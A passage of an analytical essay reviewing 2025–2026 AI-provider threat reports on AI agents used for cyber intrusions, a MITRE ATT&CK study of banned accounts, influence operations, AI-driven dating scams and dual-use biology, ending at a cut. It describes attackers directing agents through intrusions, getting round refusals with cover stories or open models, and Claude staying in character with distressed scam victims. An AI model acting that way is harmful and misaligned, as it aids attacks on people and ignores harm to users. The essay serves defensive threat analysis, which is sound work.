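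Another affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the accounts of over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of this. In a separate intrusion, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

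The attackers took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the provider into paying a ransom. Anthropic found that operators often did not understand the systems they had broken into. Like the extortionist of August 2025, they set a goal and left the model to work out how to reach it.

GTG-50029 was a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. Claude helped develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. The activist also used AI agents to take about 140,000 records, some of which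 included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

The activist then built a search engine that combined the stolen material with tens of millions of rows from other breaches, and published it on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. The activist used stolen API keys throughout the month-long campaign, and so did not pay for the AI.

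The activist broke into a third of the targets, while GTG-1002 broke into a handful of about 30. This comparison doesn't show how much the models had improved in between, because a party's website is probably easier to break into than a large technology company, and Anthropic may not have counted targets or successful entries the same way in both cases.

Anthropic rates the Russian spies' operation as less automated than those of the ShinyHunters affiliates and the activist, whose agents worked on several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision. Across the cases, people remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and deciding how to make money. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

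### What spread, and what did not need to

Scaffolding was the most important thing that spread. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 banned accounts, gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score, even though the group used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium risk. Guru, Moix and Klein attributed the higher score to the group's scaffolding, which let Claude link steps together and choose the next one based on what it had just found.

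Klein said building that scaffolding was the hardest part of the 2025 operation. By 2026 an attacker could download much of it. Several operations in Anthropic's September report used public attack frameworks such as PentAGI, or software derived from them. These frameworks direct AI agents through the stages of an intrusion, and security testers can also use them on systems they have permission to attack. The activist used one, and so did GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies, about as many targets as the Chinese state group had, in around four days by repeating one successful approach with small changes.

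The groups also worked in similar ways. The August extortionist used a file of standing instructions, and GTG-20006 also guided its agents with written instructions. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, kept its target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, and had a lead agent divide the work among many other agents. Two of its members were undergraduates. One of the group's automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month.

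Anthropic does not show that these groups learned from one another. They may not have needed to, because standing instructions and sub-agents are also ordinary ways to use a coding agent. Someone who had learned to use Claude Code for legitimate programming would already know much of the method.

Attackers mostly broke into networks in old ways, using stolen passwords, phishing, unpatched devices and services left exposed to the internet. The activist's WordPress flaw was new, but attackers have long broken into websites through flaws in their software. According to Anthropic, AI mainly reduced the work per victim, so one person could now handle dozens in parallel.

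The groups could still get Claude, so they did not need a powerful model of their own. They used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. The September report is therefore evidence that the method spread among people with bought or stolen access to Claude, but it doesn't show that the same operations would have worked with an open-weight model.

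Much of the scaffolding could probably work with another model. The activist's agents already compared findings from different AI models. GTG-50020's framework reached its model through a separate gateway, which should make it easier to swap models. A weaker substitute would fail more often, as the open-weight Kimi K3 did in AISI's simulated attack.

Attackers may be able to work with an unreliable model. GTG-1002 got into several organisations with a model that regularly invented results, because people checked its work before each important step. A group using an open-weight model could do the same checking and retry the failures, and it would not need a cover story to get the model's help once it had removed the refusals. An open model might therefore become useful for this kind of intrusion well before it matched the best closed ones.

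### Whether the November warning came first

Anthropic predicted the spread in August 2025 and again in November, when it wrote that many more attackers would "doubtless" use these techniques. The cases in the September 2026 report date from December 2025 onwards, and the activist's campaign came roughly four to six months after the November report. Based on these dates, the warning came before the wide use that Anthropic later documented.

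The November report came after the practice had begun. OpenAI's June 2025 report had mentioned a user who was researching how to automate break-ins, and by August the extortionist had let Claude Code run much of an operation. The New York University researchers had shown that much of a ransomware attack could run this way. The November report added evidence that a state group was now doing it against valuable targets.

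The apparent spread after November may also partly reflect how Anthropic gathered its cases. Its September report covers only operations that it disrupted from December onwards, so a group that had started in October could still appear as a later case. After GTG-1002, Anthropic also improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on earlier detection of autonomous attacks, so it would probably have found more such operations even if their number had stayed the same. Nobody outside the company can distinguish better detection from real growth without counts of all the operations it detected.

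Defenders could take only general lessons from the November report, namely that a model could run most of an intrusion and that one operator could attack many organisations at once. Anthropic advised security teams to try using AI to detect and respond to attacks. The September 2026 report was more useful in practice because it included indicators of compromise. Martin found that security experts had largely applauded it. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, worried that the press would blame Claude without mentioning that Anthropic had found and stopped the misuse. He warned that companies would stop publishing such cases unless governments or others encouraged or required publication.

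Faster attacks also leave less time to use any warning, as Lee argued. Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice GTG-1002, while in 2026 ShinyHunters affiliates took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that needs days to spot an operation can still warn the attackers' later targets, but the first victims have to catch the intrusion themselves. Lee's other argument, that targets no longer see the opening stages of an intrusion because these take place inside an AI provider's systems, is weaker. It holds for background research and writing attack code, but a scan still reaches the target's network, where defenders can record it.

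## A year of banned accounts mapped to hacking techniques

Anthropic's threat reports describe the cases it found most notable, so readers learn little from them about what an ordinary banned hacker wants from a model. In June 2026 Guru and colleagues looked at a much larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted each account's activity using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that the security industry already uses, so people outside Anthropic can use the results without seeing the conversations.

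### From conversations to catalogue entries

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, which is laid out as a large table. As Rees explains in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, each column is a tactic, meaning a goal such as getting into a network or stealing credentials. The cells in the column are techniques for reaching that goal, and many divide into sub-techniques. Phishing, for example, is a technique for getting into a network, and sending a malicious attachment is one of its sub-techniques. Each entry has an ID, such as T1566 for phishing. Real attackers skip columns and return to earlier ones, so the columns don't show the order of an attack.

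Guru and colleagues summarized what each account had done, identified the techniques in each summary and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. An observation therefore probably means that an account used a technique at least once, so someone who asked for malware once would count the same as someone who asked every day.

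### A score out of 100

The study also gave each account a risk score, the sum of three parts. "Threat" is about the user, "vulnerability" is about how much the model could help, and "impact" is about the harm. The name "vulnerability" is confusing because it doesn't refer to flaws in the victim's software.

In an invented example, an account's owner asks Claude Code for a program that copies passwords from web browsers and mentions a plan to sell the passwords. The program works, but there is no sign that anyone has used it on a victim. The account might score as follows.

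| Part | What raises it | Maximum | Invented account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear intent, technical skill, links to known hackers, attempts to avoid detection | 35 | 20 |
| Vulnerability | A model able to help with the harm, and an interface that can automate actions | 35 | 26 |
| Impact | Actual or potential consequences | 30 | 4 |
| Total | | 100 | 50 |

The total of 50 is slightly above the study's average of 46.8. If the owner then used the program inside a company and investigators raised the impact to 18, the total would be 64.

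Traditional formulas for security risk multiply the parts. If each of the invented account's first scores is converted to a fraction of its maximum, multiplying them gives about 6 out of 100, and an impact of zero would make the result zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to catch such an account before it had a victim, as well as an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack without bad intent. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

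### Mostly preparation

Most of the 832 account holders used Claude to prepare attacks. In all, 574 (69%) sought help with what ATT&CK calls developing capabilities, and 560 of those wanted malware. Nearly 65% wanted to disguise files or code, about 56% to collect data from a computer they had broken into, and about 55% to disable or bypass security software.

Far fewer accounts, 54 (6.5%), used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside the same network. Their average risk score was 56.4, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. This is partly a result of the scoring method, because the score rises with the harm a request could do, and moving through a victim's network is more harmful than writing code on one's own computer.

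The 6.5% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's record of a user's activity ends when it bans the account. If the ban comes while the user is still writing malware, the record won't include any later lateral movement, which the user may carry out with another model.

Guru and colleagues found only small changes in technique between the first and second six months. Account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya took the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers had moved on to more significant uses. Attackers may equally have moved their phishing to open-weight models, which could probably already write a convincing email.

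Technical skill was a poor predictor of risk. Its correlation with the rest of the risk score was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill would account for only about 8% of the variation in risk. The correlation for the number of techniques was similar, at 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

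Guru and colleagues remark that five years ago, 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation. But analysts then counted techniques that hackers had carried out, and carrying out 16 techniques against a victim is much harder than asking a model about them.

The way Anthropic chose the accounts could also have weakened both correlations. Unskilled people who did nothing very risky were probably the least likely to be banned, or to leave enough evidence for the study. Leaving them out would make skill and risk look less related than they are. The finding is still a good reason for security teams not to dismiss an attacker who seems unskilled, but it doesn't prove that skill has stopped mattering.

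The choice of interface made no measurable difference to users' scores either. About 80% of the users misused Claude Code, but those who used only the chat window or the API had similar scores. This is surprising because the formula gives extra points for Claude Code and the API.

### Why more accounts scored as risky

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for hacking and that their activity is becoming riskier. A change in shares can't show that more people are using AI for hacking, because the share of risky accounts can rise while the total number of accounts falls.

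The second claim depends on whether Anthropic was equally good at finding different kinds of account throughout the year. Suppose 300 serious hackers and 600 minor ones used Claude in each half. In the first half, Anthropic catches and documents a third of each group, so 100 of the 300 documented accounts, or 33%, are serious. In the second half, it catches and documents 250 of the serious hackers but still only 200 of the minor ones. The serious share rises to 56%, although the hackers haven't changed what they do.

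Better detection could explain the whole rise only if serious accounts became about two and a half times as likely to enter the study, relative to minor ones. That is a large but conceivable change. Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers after it caught GTG-1002 in September 2025, around the middle of the year studied. Investigators also included only accounts they knew enough about to map, so more thorough investigations would have added accounts.

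Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They argue that the rise is at least partly real because techniques used inside a victim's network, such as account discovery, became more common. This is weak support because the changes were small, and classifiers designed to catch agents working inside networks would find more of this activity.

Improvements in Claude may have raised the scores. Anthropic released more capable models during the year, and the vulnerability part of the score depends on how much the model can help. A user who made the same request in both halves of the year could therefore have scored higher the second time. The increase in danger would be real, but it would come from the model rather than from any change in the attackers.

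The grading is also somewhat circular, because Claude rated each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. That is hard to judge when Claude has written much of the code. When Guru and colleagues left this rating out, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so Claude's opinion of the users' skill didn't drive the ranking. But the check didn't test whether the other ratings were accurate, and some of those came from Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are also AI models. If Claude's skill ratings were often wrong, that would also help explain the weak correlation between skill and risk.

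The bans alone show that people sought help with nearly every stage of an attack and that at least 54 accounts used Claude to move through networks, but not how common hacking is among Claude's users or whether it is growing. For that, Anthropic would need to publish how many accounts were active, examined and banned in each half. It would also need to apply the same detection methods to both halves, for example by running its newest classifiers over a random sample of older activity, if it still has the records. Even then, the result would count accounts rather than people, and some hackers use many accounts.

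The rise probably reflects some real change, since Anthropic's individual cases from 2026 show several groups using Claude inside victims' networks, but the size of that change is unknown.

### What outsiders can do with a list of techniques

A hospital's security team will never see Anthropic's logs, but it can look up account discovery in ATT&CK under T1087 and check whether its own systems would detect it. ATT&CK contains hundreds of detection strategies for such checks. The T1087 entry is just as useful if the intruder uses an open-weight model. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has also encouraged defenders to use ATT&CK, and one of its officials said it supports sharing information in both directions (WaterISAC's *Cyber Preparedness*, 2023).

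A shared name for a technique does not guarantee a good defence against it. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 rules for detecting attacks on Windows and found that it could not judge the quality of detection from the ATT&CK labels alone. And the most common activity in the Anthropic study, writing malware, takes place on the attacker's own computer. In *Query Public AI Services* (2026), the ATT&CK entry for attackers who research their targets with public chatbots, MITRE warns that targets can't see much of this activity. In those cases, the AI provider is one of the few parties that can see it.

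That entry also shows how slowly the catalogue can change. One of its examples is the North Korean group Emerald Sleet, which MITRE calls Kimsuky. In February 2024, Microsoft described the group's searches for think tanks and experts, but MITRE didn't create the entry until March 2026. Open-weight models took much less time to catch up with the chatbots the group had used.

Guru and colleagues think the more important gap in ATT&CK is that it has no category for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack together and decides what to do next. Every one of their 13,873 observations fitted an existing category, but those categories don't capture this behaviour, which is why GTG-1002's list of techniques looked so ordinary. Guru and colleagues want new entries for it, which Anthropic has been discussing with MITRE.

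Such an entry may not belong in ATT&CK. The catalogue describes the steps of an attack, and human hacking teams also have to decide which step comes next. A login with a stolen password looks the same to the victim whether a person or a model directed it. Speed or simultaneous logins to many machines might reveal an agent, and an entry describing those signs would be more useful than one that only recorded that AI was in charge.

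In its *Updates* for October 2026, MITRE has since announced AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The additions include prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to someone else's AI system. But prompt injection is an attack on AI, which is a different problem from the one Guru and colleagues raised.

Changes to the catalogue also make it harder to compare one year with the next. More than 84% of the accounts in the study used Claude for "defense evasion", which was a single tactic in version 18. In April 2026 MITRE split it into two tactics, hiding from security tools and impairing them. Anyone who repeats the study with the current version will have to reclassify the old data before comparing the results.

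### Verizon's 2026 breach report

Part of the study had already appeared in May in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual review that draws on cases from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others. Anthropic supplied 11 months of data. According to Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the data covered 793 threat actors, who sought help with a median of 15 techniques. Fewer than 1% of them were rated high or critical risk, so the rise from 33% to 56% was almost entirely a move from low to medium risk.

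Verizon also measured how unusual the techniques were by counting how many programs on MITRE's list of known malicious software already used each one. The median technique was used by 55 programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

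This is good evidence that most users wanted help with familiar methods, but the test was poorly suited to finding new ones because analysts matched everything to a catalogue of known techniques. An agent running the whole attack, the behaviour that worried Guru and colleagues most, had no entry in the catalogue, so it could not count as rare. According to Munera, Verizon did recognise that attackers could be more sophisticated in how they chained stages together or let agents choose targets.

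Verizon's breach figures don't measure how much damage these users did. In 31% of breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, and Mishcon de Reya cites the rise as support for the trend in Anthropic's data. But Verizon's incidents ran from November 2024 to October 2025, so they overlap with Anthropic's data for only eight months. Attackers may have exploited more flaws because of AI, or because organisations were slower to fix them. The median time to fix a flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws rose from 32 to 43 days.

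THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers later studies, released around the Black Hat security conference in August, that agreed with Verizon's main conclusion. They found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the old methods. Verizon cautioned that its assessment might already be out of date, CGTN (2026) reported. Its data did not cover Claude Mythos, a model much better at finding software flaws, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Verizon was one of the organisations with early access to Mythos for defensive work.

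If most attackers want help with techniques that dozens of known programs already use, they probably don't need the best model. Many examples of such code are public, and open-weight models can learn from them too. Open models may already have been good enough for the most common requests in the study, such as writing and disguising malware, when Anthropic banned the accounts.

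## Influence operations and scams seen during preparation

Most of the hackers in Anthropic's study had used Claude to prepare attacks. People who run influence operations prepare too, and they often reveal more of their plans to the provider. An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it, for example with invented citizens on social media or fake newspapers. Social networks usually notice an operation only after its posts are circulating. Before then, the operators have to choose an audience, invent the people who will seem to be speaking, and write the posts, and many now use a chatbot for this work.

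Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations, some of which involved a lot of administrative work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude write employment contracts that required a radio station's staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also used Claude to help decide whom to fire. In Bangladesh, one person produced fabricated news in fixed batches and scheduled the videos on YouTube a month or more ahead. Listeners and viewers would have encountered only the broadcasts and the finished videos.

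Anthropic acknowledges that its "visibility into these operations ends once it's live." Anthropic then relies on public posts, press reports and data from other companies.

Developers also do not always see misuse as early as they could. In June 2026 Anthropic banned a user who was building a surveillance platform for customers in the Persian Gulf. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used them. But all nine influence operations seem to have published something before Anthropic stopped them. Two of the nine investigations began with an outside tip, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI, which had noticed a Kenyan operation returning to its own platform.

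### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

A case OpenAI published in February 2026 shows how a developer can learn from its closed model what people do with open ones. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement.

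The user proposed six tactics. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, and pose as foreign residents of Japan to email Japanese politicians complaining about her views on immigration. They would stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and draw attention to American tariffs and away from China. They would also spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

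ChatGPT refused to help, and the user stopped. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The report covered every line of attack except Inner Mongolia. According to the user's text, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont".

OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and the harm tariffs did to Japanese farmers. In November a second version appeared in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected their mistake. Hardly anyone saw these posts. No video on the channel had more than four views, and the most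 popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably found only part of it.

The same user had asked ChatGPT to edit other reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The reports described 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams in other provinces, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. To silence one dissident, Hui Bo, operators had posted insults under his tweets, waited for him to argue back, and then reported his replies to X as abuse. They had also falsely announced the death of another dissident, Jie Lijian, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone.

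OpenAI could match several of these claims to public evidence. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the false obituary in 2023. X had restricted Hui's account, and five accounts impersonating him had appeared on Bluesky on a single day. The user also described a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents. Its name matched the logo of a site OpenAI had exposed in May 2024.

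OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove other claims, which left no traces to search for. The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, and quoted an official who said that colleagues had forged papers from an American county court. The matching details make it likely that the user had inside knowledge, though someone who writes reports for superiors has a reason to exaggerate. At least one figure was unflattering, since fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts the user's unit had made on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments (less than 0.3%).

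### Where the refused work went

OpenAI learned about the use of open-weight models from the same account. In one monthly report, the user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, with Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. Together, the user's reports described AI running on local machines for monitoring, profiling people, translating and writing. None of that work passed through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI found out about it because the user wanted help wording a report.

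OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used these models, and it had no direct evidence of which model, if any, had replaced ChatGPT in the Takaichi operation. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) went further and reported that the campaign had probably used locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's own report concludes that the operation went ahead without OpenAI's model, but it mentions local models only in connection with the wider effort. A Pixiv user who posted under the hashtag had labelled four of five cartoons as AI-generated, but DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 write text, so those cartoons must have come from something else.

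The case looks like displacement to another model, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The user already had a plan when ChatGPT refused, and the operation followed most of it. A local model may have refined the draft, a colleague may have refined it by hand, or the team may have carried it out roughly as written. In the last two cases, the refusal hardly hindered the operators, and they didn't switch to another model because of it.

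The user also never left ChatGPT for good. Other operators mix models too. Nimmo and colleagues described a returning Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video models. In the February report, a user who wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. A provider can learn from such users about the parts of an operation that run elsewhere, but only until they find an open model good enough for every step or become more careful.

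OpenAI's view of the Chinese operation depended on one person's habit of using ChatGPT to edit status reports, a task that does not require a leading model. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI had evidence of only one account used by the agency. The user described hundreds of operators. The others may have avoided ChatGPT or used it without OpenAI connecting them to the police.

### A French advertising firm with 70 news sites

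Anthropic had a more complete view of an operation run by LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The firm registered the domains for about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025. It gave each site a matching X account and fictitious journalists, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles, roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages.

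The firm used Claude to write new articles and to rewrite real ones by working journalists. Every prompt specified the same format, with a set length and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that software could publish the result automatically and search engines would rank the site higher. Claude sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for readers in different countries, or added politics to a story that had none.

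The network looks like a business that sold influence to whoever paid. It focused on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and took different political sides in different places. Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had an interest in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, because 318 articles dealt with Congo and most of them supported its government. Those articles were under 4% of the total, although the Congolese site had the most popular X account in the network's early weeks. Anthropic could not identify any customer and found no sign that a government was giving instructions.

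The sites looked independent of one another, but Anthropic could trace all of them to one Claude account. They also shared a single hosting setup, and Anthropic published its identifier so that other companies could look for the rest of the operation. An attentive outsider might also have found the connection, because on 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

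Anthropic writes that it disrupted the operation early, before it could build a real audience. But the sites had been publishing since at least September, and Anthropic stopped them in December at the earliest. They had about three months or more to find readers, and most of the articles Anthropic identified had attracted little visible interest. The ban may have prevented later success, or the sites might never have found an audience even without it.

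### How far the content travelled

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined OpenAI and began helping to write its threat reports. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories by how far their content spreads. Anthropic rated the first two examples in the table, and OpenAI rated the rest.

| Category | Where the content spreads | Example |
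|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 tweets praising a Kenyan minister |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The French firm's news sites |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Comments written by a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network |
| 4 | Mainstream media | African news articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who seems not to exist |
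| 5 | Celebrities, politicians and other prominent people | A Russian-run think tank in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the operations described here |

Most ratings have been low. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the first five operations OpenAI disclosed, in May 2024, scored above 2. In September 2026, Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations it disclosed, placing one in Category 4, three in Category 3 and four lower. The Category 4 operation was the Russian one in the Central African Republic, which broadcast its content daily on an FM radio station. Similarly, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful breakout for a Chinese campaign against American data centres.

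The Rybar case offers a rough test of how much the text itself matters. A user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since the tweets came from the same batch, OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, but the difference is very large, and a better model would not have given the smaller account more followers.

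Brookings, the think tank that published the scale, presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring whether anyone's behaviour changed, so an operation can score high with very few readers. In February 2026 OpenAI put a campaign supporting Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, at the low end of Category 4. Regional news sites had run some of its articles, but its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and its posts got single-digit engagement.

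*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related criticism, that the scale works best for operations that need to go viral. Much of the Chinese police work did not need to. Someone who receives terrorist images in private messages, or reads their own obituary, suffers even if nobody else sees them. The ChatGPT user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up altogether, and OpenAI warned against taking these claims lightly. In another case, OpenAI rated the public part of an operation at the low end of Category 2 but had too little evidence to assess the covert part.

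In October 2026 OpenAI reported two more successful operations. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026) described them as the first high-impact campaigns the company had disclosed, although OpenAI had already placed two operations at the low end of Category 4 in February. The Iranian operation scored 4. Its operators invented at least seven journalists, who placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles often drew little reaction from readers.

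The Russian operation scored 5. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank headed by an invented woman called Mia Clark. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government publicly denied the claim.

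*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians. So AI-written articles were not the main reason for the centre's success. ChatGPT helped the operators manage the centre and produce fakes such as supposedly leaked documents, but the operation still needed real staff, a plausible institution and a time when people were ready to believe the worst.

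### Scams in which the model talks to the victim

OpenAI divides a typical scam into three stages: making contact (the ping), stirring up an emotion such as love or fear (the zing), and taking the money (the sting). Scammers can use a model at every stage, so the provider may keep seeing the operation long after it starts contacting victims.

One network, probably based in Cambodia, advertised a dating and escort service to Indonesian men on social media. The ads targeted people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed victims to pay for a series of "missions". Once the scammers thought they had got as much money as they could from a victim, they blocked him.

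The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. They asked it to translate between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to write daily reports listing how much they hoped to take from each man in a final payment, which they called the "kill". One user asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Judging by their prompts, the scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not check the sums. OpenAI named the operation "Date Bait" and banned the ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

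Anthropic found a much larger operation, which it called GTG-15001. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps, mostly for users in the United States, and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users, an average of at most 94 per user. Users paid for these conversations by buying more coins once they had used up their allowance.

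About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They handled users who wanted proof that they were talking to a real person. A small model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap, so their conversations were partly automated too.

The conversations Anthropic had did not show that the business was a fraud. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single exchange revealed how the studio made its money. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude recognised in its internal reasoning that the user was being harmed but still replied in character. Some of those users had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress.

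The clearest evidence of deceit was in the studio's technical documents. The developers had built one feature that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and another that could hide outside payment pages during the review. They had also varied the code between apps so that Apple and Google would not notice the apps were related. Anthropic gave the details to both companies, which could use them to find similar apps, regardless of which model those apps ran on.

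The French firm's articles attracted few readers, while thousands of people talked to the dating personas. Scammers can buy access to people through advertisements and app stores, and they make money from anyone who responds. Propagandists usually have to persuade many people, most of whom have no reason to listen to an unknown account. Low engagement with influence operations is therefore no reason to expect AI scams to fail too.

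### Warnings about people and methods

Open-weight models could already write this sort of text when the operations took place. DeepSeek-R1 had been available for nine months when the Chinese user asked for the plan against Takaichi, and for 13 months when OpenAI published the case. If the user's reports were true, police teams were already testing open models before OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosure came too late to warn that open models would one day support such work.

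It did offer information about the people involved and how they worked. Social networks could search for the hashtags and look out for groups of reports meant to get a dissident suspended. Dissidents could learn that a sudden wave of insults might be an attempt to provoke a reply. An editor who receives an article from an unknown academic can check whether the person exists. OpenAI did this when it searched the University of Bergen's records for Manuel Godsin's supposed doctorate and found nothing. These measures work equally well against an operation that uses an open model.

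Open models can already write a batch of 50 tweets, whereas a long automated break-in would require a better one. The most demanding deceptions might also require a better model. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts in his name. Keeping that up without arousing suspicion is harder than writing slogans, but Anthropic does not report whether a weaker model could have done it.

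Open models may also change what propagandists ask for, even if the writing doesn't improve. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A model without refusal training would probably have supplied the names.

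## Biological research reached through resellers

Anthropic usually knows what a user wanted when it bans an extortionist or the owner of a network of fake news sites, but in biology it often can't tell. The September 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons, but Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. As far as the company knows, no private company had published such evidence about its own platform before.

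Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries, and it withheld the technical details. Common Dreams, quoting NBC News, reports that in each case the company suspected a link to a government or military in a country it does not serve, saw the users deliberately hiding their identities and locations, or both.

### Dual use

Biological research is often dual use, meaning the same knowledge can help or harm people. Several countries tried to make a weapon from botulinum toxin, and doctors now use tiny doses to treat migraines. Gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property, can show which natural strains of a virus to watch for. It can also produce a more dangerous virus, which someone could misuse or a laboratory could release by accident.

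A user who announces a plan to hurt people is easy to refuse and report, and is probably not very skilled. A serious weapons programme could look like ordinary science, even to the people working in it. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after a promotion. So even if Anthropic could read a scientist's intentions perfectly, it might still not know what the work was for. Anthropic also had a practical reason not to accuse or name these working scientists, since exposure could put them in danger.

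### The five cases

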